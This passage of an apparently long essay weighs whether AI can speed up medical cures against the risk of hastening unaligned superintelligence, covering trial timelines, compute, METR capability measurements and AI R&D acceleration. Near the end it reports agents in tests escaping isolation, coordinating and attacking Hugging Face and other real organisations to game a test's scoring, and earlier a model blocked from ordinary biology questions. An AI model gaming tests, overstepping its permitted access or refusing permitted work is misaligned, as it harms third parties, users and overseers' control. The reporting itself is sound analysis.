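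Hard diseases make the problem worse, because researchers often need several attempts and learn from each failure. Three full rounds of trials in sequence would take 22.5 years at 7.5 years each, or 4.5 years at 1.5 years each. Real failures often come before the end of phase 3, so 22.5 years is somewhat too high. Still, whether AI could cure such a disease within a decade depends much more on how long the trials take than on how clever the AI is.

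More new drugs could arrive each year even if each one still took years to develop. If AI let companies start testing ten times as many good candidates every year from now on, patients would see no increase in new medicines for seven years, but could then get ten times as many each year. That would require money, laboratories and, above all, enough patients willing to join trials. For a rare disease, trials of ten times as many candidates would soon run out of patients.

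### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Writing in 2024, he thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026.

He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major advance a year in its tools and techniques, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He thinks these advances could come at least ten times faster with much more talent. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise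 that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or human technicians, and invents new methods. This answers the common complaint that AI can only analyse existing data. An AI that can run a laboratory can collect better data, although the time cells take to grow still limits how fast it can work.

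The limits he names are serious. Living things and equipment work only so fast, and many experiments have to happen in order. Some data do not exist yet, and biological systems are so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part. Laws, institutions and people's habits also slow progress, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He is therefore "very skeptical" that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year. But he thinks intelligence can find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing cell models that replace some animal experiments.

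Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so it takes a large study to tell the benefit from chance. This is consistent with a standard result in statistics that the number of patients needed for the same certainty falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also approve outstanding treatments faster, and the COVID mRNA vaccines took nine months. Amodei thinks a very good drug could get through trials and approval in about a year, as in the last row of the table, which would leave time for a few attempts within a decade.

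Researchers could test the COVID vaccines quickly because the infection was acute and spreading everywhere, so they could count cases in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months. Trials of drugs for early Alzheimer's disease take longer because the decline is slow. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for ageing, which takes decades, and thinks researchers will need reliable biological markers that show sooner whether a treatment is working.

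He lists what the compressed century might bring, though he says he did not use a rigorous method to make the list. It includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by at least 95%, preventing Alzheimer's, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He is less sure that doctors could reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's.

*f* depends heavily on how much of the list comes true. Transformer reports more than 188,000 cancer deaths a week, or about 9.8 million a year, about 16% of all deaths. A 95% cut would prevent 9.3 million cancer deaths a year. If that were superintelligence's only medical benefit, the break-even risk without direct benefits would be about 0.11 percentage points per year of acceleration, compared with 0.6 points in the earlier example. An *f* of 0.8 also requires ending most other causes of death, and probably much of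 ageing.

### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Javorsky thinks Amodei has misjudged what is holding medicine back. In her essay *How AI Can, and Can’t, Cure Cancer* (2026), she asks whether a lack of intelligence is the obstacle to solving each problem and, if so, whether today's AI can already supply it. She is enthusiastic about AI for detecting breast cancer, designing drugs and helping surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Start-ups and universities build such tools from carefully chosen data. In her view, companies that promise a cure from superintelligence gain credibility from these successes, even though they are building something very different.

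She told the Center for Humane Technology that the world already has more scientists than it can equip with laboratories, and that medical knowledge has grown enormously while the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat. Drug costs support her argument, since the cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, even as computers became far more powerful. Her claim that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days has weaker support. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *AI and Cancer* trace it to a 2011 paper that gives no method for the estimate.

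Amodei could reply that the effect of adding more papers and scientists is a poor guide to what extraordinary scientists would achieve. If progress depends on a few inventions like CRISPR, a much more creative researcher might add far more than thousands of ordinary studies. Neither he nor Javorsky has direct evidence about a laboratory run by AI that is smarter than any human, because none exists.

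Javorsky's point about data is harder to answer. Biologists have no set of rules for the human body comparable to the equations physicists can give an AI, and they often lack the measurements they need. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that stops responding to a drug. A biopsy captures some of its cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so nobody can watch those same cells evolve. Old laboratory records will not fill the gap, because researchers often did not record details that later mattered. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, adds that robots still struggle with much laboratory work, although he thinks superintelligence and better hardware could change that.

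Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out that raising the odds that a drug works does not by itself make it faster to prove that it works. Doctors have to wait five years to learn whether even a very effective drug keeps patients free of cancer for that long. An early marker, such as a protein in the blood, could shorten the wait in later trials, and AI might help find one. But researchers first have to run slow trials to check the marker against what eventually happens to patients.

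Javorsky also objects to the cost of AI. She compares more than $540 billion of spending on AI in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion, a ratio of 75 to 1. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the AI spending pays for many uses besides medicine, the institute is only one source of money for cancer research, and investors who gave up on AI would not necessarily fund biology. Her claim that venture funding for new biotechnology ideas is at a ten-year low is more relevant, since good drug candidates cannot enter trials without funding.

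Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a more personal reason to want Amodei to be right, because she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of several cancers. He mentored her when she was a student and had just learned about the mutation. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), she writes that surgeons recently removed her ovaries, at 35, and that by age 40 carriers of her mutation face a one-in-four risk of breast cancer. She still hopes superhuman AI will be delayed.

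One of her reasons is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI improves fastest where it can practise endlessly and see the results at once, as in chess, and nobody can experiment freely on cancer patients. She also thinks people have barely begun to use the AI they have. AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development, but her PhD students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and would welcome ever more powerful systems if curing cancer were all they did. She mainly objects that their other effects are arriving faster than institutions can handle.

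Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier that summer. Anthropic feared people might use Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so it at first blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Faster progress in capabilities didn't help cancer researchers here because nobody was ready to let them use the model.

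### What a slowdown would delay

A slowdown at the frontier, whether a pause or a speed limit, would affect some medical gains much more than others.

A pause in frontier AI development would barely affect efforts to make better use of existing AI. Hospitals could go on adopting tools that read mammograms, and companies could keep using AlphaFold, toxicity predictors and today's language models. Insilico's trial would not be delayed. If trials and approval take seven years, most of the drugs that will reach patients before the end of 2033 have already left discovery, and a pause beginning now could slow them only by delaying better tools for running trials. A badly written law might also restrict specialised medical systems, but a law could slow frontier development without doing so.

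Other gains need stronger general-purpose AI, such as a model that can plan a research programme, direct a robotic laboratory and learn from failed experiments. A slowdown would delay these gains, and some patients would die waiting. The loss might be much smaller than the length of the slowdown suggests if laboratory work and trials took up most of the research time, and larger if the models could shorten both.

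Only superintelligence seems likely to end ageing or cure nearly every disease within a few years, and even it may not. Amodei's forecast assumes millions of fast copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners across most fields, which is at least very close to what other writers call superintelligence. A slowdown in AI progress could delay these gains by as long as it lasts, but only if a lack of intelligence is what limits medical progress.

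Suppose that a superintelligence capable of designing a treatment for Alzheimer's arrives in 2032, but that it needs data from a long study of patients that ends in 2036. With three years of trials, patients get the treatment in 2039. Had the AI arrived two years later, in 2034, they would still get it in 2039. In general,

*treatment date = the later of A and B, plus T*

where *A* is the date the AI arrives, *B* is the date the necessary data and equipment are ready, and *T* is the time for trials, approval and delivery. As before, a long *T* does not make an earlier AI less valuable. A late *B* does, because then the AI has to wait whenever it arrives.

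If Javorsky is right about data, *B* is often later than *A*. A modest slowdown would then do patients little harm, and the middle term of the inequality, *d·D·f*, would be larger than their actual loss. Governments could also speed up cures during the slowdown by funding better data and faster trials. If Amodei is right, AI would design the missing studies and build the instruments, so *B* depends on *A* and each year of slowdown would delay cures by close to a year. Treatments for Alzheimer's and ageing probably need years of new human data, while a vaccine against a well-understood virus may not, so the answer probably differs by disease.

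## Whether medical AI brings dangerous AI closer

The argument for net harm assumes that a medical advance also speeds up general AI capabilities. Whether it does depends on the system, and three examples cover most of the range: AlphaFold; Evo 2, a larger model from the non-profit Arc Institute trained on DNA sequences; and a frontier general-purpose model, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Claude, used in a laboratory.

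Any of these could hasten superintelligence by supplying methods that other developers reuse, or by raising demand for AI chips. They could also draw investors and researchers into AI, or make the public less willing to support limits on it.

### Methods and chips

AlphaFold's central method has little obvious use outside biology. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral explains that AlphaFold 2 succeeded by using the evolutionary history of proteins. Two amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together, because a mutation in one can make the protein fall apart unless the other changes to compensate. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives, finds the amino acids that have changed together and infers which of them are close to each other. Software has no comparable evolutionary history, so this technique doesn't help anyone build an AI that writes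 code.

Ideas have also moved from general AI into biology. *Biological Molecules as Language* describes ESMFold2, an open protein model that came close to AlphaFold 3's performance. Its developers refined AlphaFold 3's design with insights from large language models. Evo 2 likewise applies a language model's approach to DNA. A biology team might still invent a training method that works for general AI too. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in general-purpose AI have come increasingly from post-training (further training after the long first stage) and from extra computation while a model is in use. Developers can improve both without protein research.

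The evidence on chips is better. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all built for biology. Where Epoch AI could estimate the computation used in training, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A training run at the top of that range costs millions of dollars, perhaps close to ten million, but uses about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier run. In separate Epoch AI data, the largest protein language models use about ten times as much computation as specialised models like AlphaFold, which would put those specialised models roughly 1,000 times below the frontier.

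If 100 teams each spent $10 million a year on training runs of the largest size, they would spend $1 billion in total. That is about 0.2% of the $540 billion that Javorsky gives for AI spending in 2026 in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds biologists back more than a shortage of computing power, so most of them couldn't make good use of that much computing power anyway. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. These figures are incomplete because few developers publish enough to estimate how much computation they use, and little is known about drug companies' in-house models. But specialised biology models couldn't affect the chip market much unless there were an enormous hidden programme.

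### Money, people and goodwill

A medical tool with no technical link to superintelligence could still bring it closer by making investors more enthusiastic about AI, and even a small effect would matter. Suppose enthusiasm for medical AI raised spending on frontier AI by 1% for four years, and this made progress 0.5% faster. A superintelligence that would have taken four years would arrive about a week sooner. In the earlier worked example, a week's acceleration caused 1.6 million expected deaths if each year of acceleration added 1 percentage point of risk.

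Still, 1% of current AI spending is more than $5 billion a year, which is a lot to credit to protein prediction when investors can also see chatbots and coding assistants earning money. The main evidence that medical hopes attract this money is that executives keep appealing to them. The Center for Humane Technology's interview with Javorsky opens with clips of Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, talking about curing cancer or other diseases. The clips show that the promise is popular with AI companies, but not how much money it raises.

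The evidence on talent is weaker still. Universities built most of the publicly documented models in Epoch AI's database, although companies are more prominent among the 72 best-known ones. Most people who build biology models therefore don't work for a company trying to build superintelligence. DeepMind is an important exception. The AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog that calls Hassabis a crank, reports that some of DeepMind's scientists moved to other teams there and others to Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. If that is right, medical AI can both supply researchers to a frontier company and draw them away, but a hostile account of a single company can't show which effect is larger.

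Public goodwill may be the most important of these indirect effects, though nobody seems to have measured it. Tristan Harris, who interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology, recalls a Senate forum on AI where, for people with cancer in the family, hope for a cure outweighed any reason to slow down. If the success of specialised tools strengthens that hope, as Javorsky thinks, AlphaFold's fame could weaken support for limits on systems that have almost nothing in common with it.

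Harris and Javorsky are both campaigners, and the promise of cures does not seem to have won the public over. Most Americans in September's AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, after years of hearing that it would cure cancer. Specialised tools could even make limits on frontier AI more popular, by showing patients that medical progress need not wait for superintelligence. Javorsky herself uses them to argue this. To help settle the matter, researchers could tell half the participants in a survey about a specialised tool's medical success, then ask all of them whether they support such limits.

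### The three systems compared

| | AlphaFold | Evo 2 | Frontier general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, relative to the frontier | About a thousandth | About a hundredth | It is the frontier |
| Methods it offers to general AI | Few | Few, since it borrows from language models | All of them |
| Can it help to build its successor? | No | No | Yes, by writing code and running experiments |
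| Main way it could hasten superintelligence | Fame and investment | Fame and investment | Directly |

AlphaFold may therefore add almost nothing to the risk. Suppose a similar tool saved 100,000 lives and, solely by influencing investors, brought superintelligence forward by one hour. By the break-even formula, it would do net harm only if each year of acceleration raised the probability of catastrophe by more than about 11 percentage points. Evo 2 is bigger and more flexible, but the same reasoning applies.

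Improving a frontier model is itself progress towards superintelligence, even when the purpose is medical. A company that wants its model to plan better experiments has to make it better at reasoning, using software and recovering from mistakes. Its engineers need the same abilities to build the next model. A hospital that only uses last year's model contributes much less to this progress, because it contributes only the fee it pays.

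The label "medical AI" can hide this difference. Epoch AI's database also includes research agents that combine a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, with instructions and tools for biology. A company can market such an agent as a specialised product, but improvements to the underlying model also improve the agent, and the agent's users help pay for that model.

### Differential technological development

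If some kinds of medical AI are much safer than others, governments and companies could build those first. Bostrom proposed the general idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some power over how fast each technology develops and in what order they arrive. Imperfectly enforced rules may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but even one breach might be fatal if the technology is self-replicating nanobots that could destroy the natural world.

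His examples from biology include vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, which he wanted to come before biological weapons. By that standard, an AI tool for designing vaccines ranks above AlphaFold's work on cancer, because vaccines also protect against engineered pandemics. A cancer drug doesn't reduce the danger from AI, so the case for developing it is that it helps patients while adding little risk.

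In the same passage, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. So the principle does not determine which technologies should come first, though many people now cite it as a reason to slow general-purpose AI. People who want to delay superintelligence must also argue that the extra time would make it safer.

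The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes that claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), probably the strongest recent version of the proposal. He wants humanity to rule out AGI and superintelligence for now and build other kinds of AI instead. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is very capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but not very capable. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier than systems with one, so Aguirre would allow them under careful management, but he would not allow a system with all three.

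The chapter *Engineering the future* applies this to medicine. Aguirre would give powerful tools to the world's millions of scientists rather than run a million genius-level AIs in a data centre. Engineers could also combine several limited systems under human oversight. For autonomous systems, he wants guarantees like those in other safety-critical industries, where engineers publish the probability of failure and the reasoning behind it.

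Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost". He says that humanity can wait until it knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. But almost everyone will enjoy them only if the wait is fairly short. About 620 million people, roughly 7.5% of everyone now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. Tools would save some of them, and superintelligence might not have saved the rest, but the loss would still be large.

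Javorsky thinks that, besides specialised AI, medicine needs to get promising discoveries out of the laboratory faster and fix the parts of the medical system that hold up progress. Her view strengthens the proposal because it implies that patients would lose less from the delay.

### Barnett's objection

In February 2026, Guy Raveh suggested almost exactly this division in a comment on Barnett's post. He thought most of AI's scientific advances had come from biological AI systems, and most of its problems from large language models. Barnett replied on 21 March that he expected more from general-purpose agents, and predicted that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's. He argued that the agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so people can't remove the danger without also losing some of the usefulness.

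Even if he is right about where the medical gains will come from, he could be wrong that they can't be separated from the danger, so the two claims need separate tests.

The record so far does not favour general-purpose agents. Insilico's software chose rentosertib's target and designed the molecule for a specific medical purpose, and scientists widely use AlphaFold. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found a strong positive association between AlphaFold 2 and experimental output, which suggests that laboratories can use a narrow tool in their existing work without an agent to run them. But the association does not prove that AlphaFold caused the extra output, or that the extra output led to cures. Capable agents are also very new, so the achievements of older, narrower systems can't refute Barnett's prediction about them.

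Charlie Guthmann, another of Barnett's commenters, had already given a more serious reason for doubt, which is that ideas take a long time to become approved drugs. Researchers had basically linked the protein IL-23 to Crohn's disease by about 2000, yet Skyrizi, a drug that acts on it, reached patients only a few years ago. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, he expected no significant effect on the drugs people use until the early 2040s. He added that many people still smoke even though they know they shouldn't.

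Barnett's partial answer is that an agent that only designs molecules would be held up by the same pipeline, but one that can do almost any job could help build factories, run trials and manage deliveries. Guthmann also suggests that a model with a thorough knowledge of medicine would be enough for good primary care in poorer countries. If so, some of the largest benefits of general-purpose AI might come from using existing systems more widely, without developing more capable ones.

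*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disagrees with Barnett more directly. It argues that AI performs best when developers concentrate on one domain, and that medicine should use the strongest available specialist systems, combined where necessary. This might work well for one disease with a clear research plan. But in open-ended research, a person or an AI has to decide which system to use, notice when its answer is wrong and change the plan. Scientists doing this work limit the speed of the whole system, while an AI doing it starts to resemble the general-purpose agent that the proposal was meant to avoid.

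The release of Fable 5 gives some support to Barnett's claim that usefulness and danger go together, because Anthropic's precaution against biological weapons also hindered cancer researchers. A developer can't easily remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon without also removing some that biologists need.

Still, a safer agent could be worth having even if it were somewhat less useful. Suppose that requiring a scientist to approve every major step made such systems 20% less useful but removed 80% of the danger. In the earlier example, with no direct medical benefit and 1 point of risk per year, getting superintelligence a week sooner would then save about 0.44 million lives on net instead of losing about 0.65 million. The 20% and 80% are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. Such a rule could also be hard to keep, because a rival could sell a faster agent that did not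 wait for approval.

Another of Barnett's commenters, Aaron, questioned his view that a very powerful technology could cure ageing just as easily as it could destroy humanity. Curing ageing is a specific goal that an AI would have to pursue, whereas humanity's destruction could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. If Aaron is right, more capability makes both outcomes possible, but only good alignment makes the cure more likely than the catastrophe. Barnett's point that the two can't be separated would then be a reason to wait for better alignment rather than to accept the danger.

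### Writing the difference into rules

Existing laws do not reliably favour specialised systems. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) claims that, after lobbying by large AI companies, the EU's AI Act placed more restrictions on some specialised models than on general ones. The paper compares this to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist can. Part of the difficulty is practical, because rules written for particular tasks are hard to apply to a model that people can adapt to almost any purpose, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

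*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, recommends that agencies use a narrow tool wherever they have the data, methods and expertise to build one. Hospitals could follow the same rule for reading mammograms, because radiologists have already labelled huge numbers of them. But the paper also says that a narrow tool often won't be viable, and one probably wouldn't be for planning research into a poorly understood disease.

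Governments could instead limit the computation used to train a model, so they would not have to decide what counts as medical. A limit of 10²⁵ operations, for example, would be about a tenth of the computation used in today's frontier runs and about ten times that used in the largest biology runs. It would need regular review, because the computation used to train the leading protein language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest biology runs would reach the limit in less than two years. A limit on training would also miss some of the progress that now comes from using more computation when a model runs.

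Biology models can be misused, so a government that exempted them from limits on frontier AI would still have to regulate them. A tool that helps a scientist design a vaccine or predict how a virus behaves might also help someone trying to cause harm. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of the models that are not frontier language models, compared with 95% of those that are, though many of the models without safeguards may be harmless. Evo 2's developers excluded certain virus sequences from its training data, but if a model is available for anyone to download, users can train it further and restore what the developers left out.

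A US executive order, since revoked, addressed this danger by setting a lower reporting threshold for biological sequence models than for other AI models, at 10²³ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. A government can favour specialised AI and still have a rule like this, because it can ask the makers of a virus model for safeguards without restricting protein prediction for cancer drugs.

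### If someone else would have made the same advance

Other teams have usually matched advances in protein prediction quickly. According to *Protein modeling in the AlphaFold era*, the biochemist David Baker's laboratory followed the first AlphaFold with a similar method, trRosetta, published in 2020. IntuitionLabs' *Comparing AI Biology Foundation Models* dates AlphaFold 3 to 2024 and two comparable models, Chai-1 and Boltz-2, to 2024 and 2025. Without AlphaFold 3, biologists might therefore still have had something like it fairly soon.

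These short gaps show how quickly other teams can follow an advance, but they probably understate how long those teams would have taken to make it themselves. Rivals could study what DeepMind had done, and ESMFold2's developers started from AlphaFold 3's design. Without that earlier work, they might have taken years longer.

Rivals reduce an advance's medical benefit as well as its effect on timelines. In the invented cancer case, suppose a rival would have made the same improvement four months later. The biologists could then have used the rival's model, so the company's advance brings the drug forward by four months instead of two years, and saves about 17,000 people instead of 100,000. If its effect on superintelligence shrinks in the same proportion, the advance brings superintelligence forward by 3.5 days instead of 21.

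The number of lives saved per day of acceleration has not changed, so the break-even risk is still about 0.62 points a year. Competition makes the company's decision matter only a sixth as much, but an advance that was harmful before is still harmful. If the company excuses the danger because somebody else would have built the model anyway, it can't also take credit for all the lives the drug saves.

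The two effects need not shrink equally. If the rival would never have let biologists use its model, the first company's advance would still bring the drug two years sooner but superintelligence only a few days sooner, so the advance would look much better. It would look worse if news of it led rivals to spend more and work faster, because superintelligence would come even sooner and no additional patients would benefit.

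## Whether dangerous capabilities will arrive before alignment is solved

The size of the alignment lag depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive and when adequate alignment methods do, and nobody knows either date. Forecasting only one of them is not enough to show that there will be a lag.

Suppose a person thinks dangerous capabilities are equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2050, and adequate alignment methods are equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or never. If the two dates are independent, capabilities come first in six of the nine combinations, a 67% chance. If the person ruled out 2050 for capabilities, the chance would rise to 83%. If they instead learned that alignment is solvable, and so ruled out "never", it would fall to 50%.

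The date when dangerous capabilities arrive and the date when alignment is solved are probably linked, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring both forward. The lag between them would then depend on whether AI helps more with building capable systems or with making them safe.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed timing people on a large set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

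METR updated the measure on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has a horizon of about one working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working year in about 20 months.

In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This is partly because it is hard to know how long people need for the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at one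 week might really be two days, or more than two weeks.

The choice of tasks may matter more. Companies train models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

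AI companies now publish figures from their own work too. OpenAI's update *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that the well-known trend lines are misleading. He looks at the tasks AI completes 80% of the time, and adjusts OpenAI's numbers upwards because researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks or faulty tools.

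| Tasks | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | 50% (METR's usual standard) | About a working week |
| METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 4 hours |
| OpenAI's own research, October | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's own research, as Naam adjusts it | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Google's own work | 80% | 9 minutes |

Some of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. A week's work on METR's scale could therefore be half a day's work for an OpenAI researcher. That would explain most of the difference at a success rate of about 50%, but not the difference at 80%, where Naam finds that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

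OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents have improved more at occasionally finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. They succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at tasks half as long in March. Naam finds much slower growth at the 80% level. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may simply have changed which tasks they give the agents.

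Unreliable agents can still be dangerous. An agent with a 50% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But a safety method that worked half the time would be close to useless. Dangerous capabilities may therefore arrive while AI is still too unreliable for researchers to trust it with their safety work.

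### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI makes AI research faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive much sooner than past progress suggests. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the pace stayed doubled, a system four years away at the old pace would arrive in two, and alignment research would also have to go twice as fast to be ready in time.

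METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, tentatively about 80%, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam believes Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which could explain the lower figure. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it, but other inputs still could.

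Even the phrase "twice as fast" is open to doubt. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which marks the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A model that gains five points on an index one year and ten the next has not necessarily improved twice as much in the second year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He also wrote that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research,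 though it is hard to say by how much. He said METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

METR saw no strong bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more. Ideas are one possible bottleneck. According to Infobae, the OpenAI researchers who worked on the first long stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. Going by these few people's recollections, AI may start contributing ideas about capabilities before ideas about safety.

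### When the dangerous systems might come

Forecasters disagree by decades. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI keeps improving its own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI research will be close to full automation by the end of 2027.

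Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In its fast version, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it would complete tasks that take them more than a year. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates what AI does on real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. The group has since revised its forecasts.

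An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave forecasts at the slow end of the range. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

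Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. An AI could automate AI research, or break into thousands of networks, long before it met that standard. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, which is some reason to expect earlier dates than the panel gave.

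Short timelines generally strengthen the argument for net harm. The three weeks lost in the invented cancer case are about 3% of the time left to prepare if superintelligence is two years away, and about 0.2% if it is 24 years away. Short timelines can also reduce the direct medical benefit. The cancer drug arrives two years sooner than it otherwise would, but it would save fewer people if superintelligence produced a better treatment before either date.

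If timelines are long, alignment researchers are more likely to finish before dangerous capabilities arrive, in which case the argument for net harm fails. Patients also have more to gain from ordinary drugs, since they may have to rely on them for decades. But alignment methods could be just as inadequate in 2050 as they are now if hardly anybody worked on them, or if the problem turned out to be much harder than building the AI.

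### Signs that alignment is behind

The clearest evidence of a lag came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the swarm that alarmed Amodei. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

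The agents were trying to do well on a test, and they treated other people's computers as a means to that end. They apparently did not want power or wish anyone harm. A much more capable system with the same habit could be very dangerous even without a hostile goal. But this was one test at one company, so we can't infer from it how often agents behave like this in ordinary use.

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Human error in setting up the tests contributed. But developers of more dangerous systems will also make mistakes, and a well-aligned agent should stop when it notices that its target is real.

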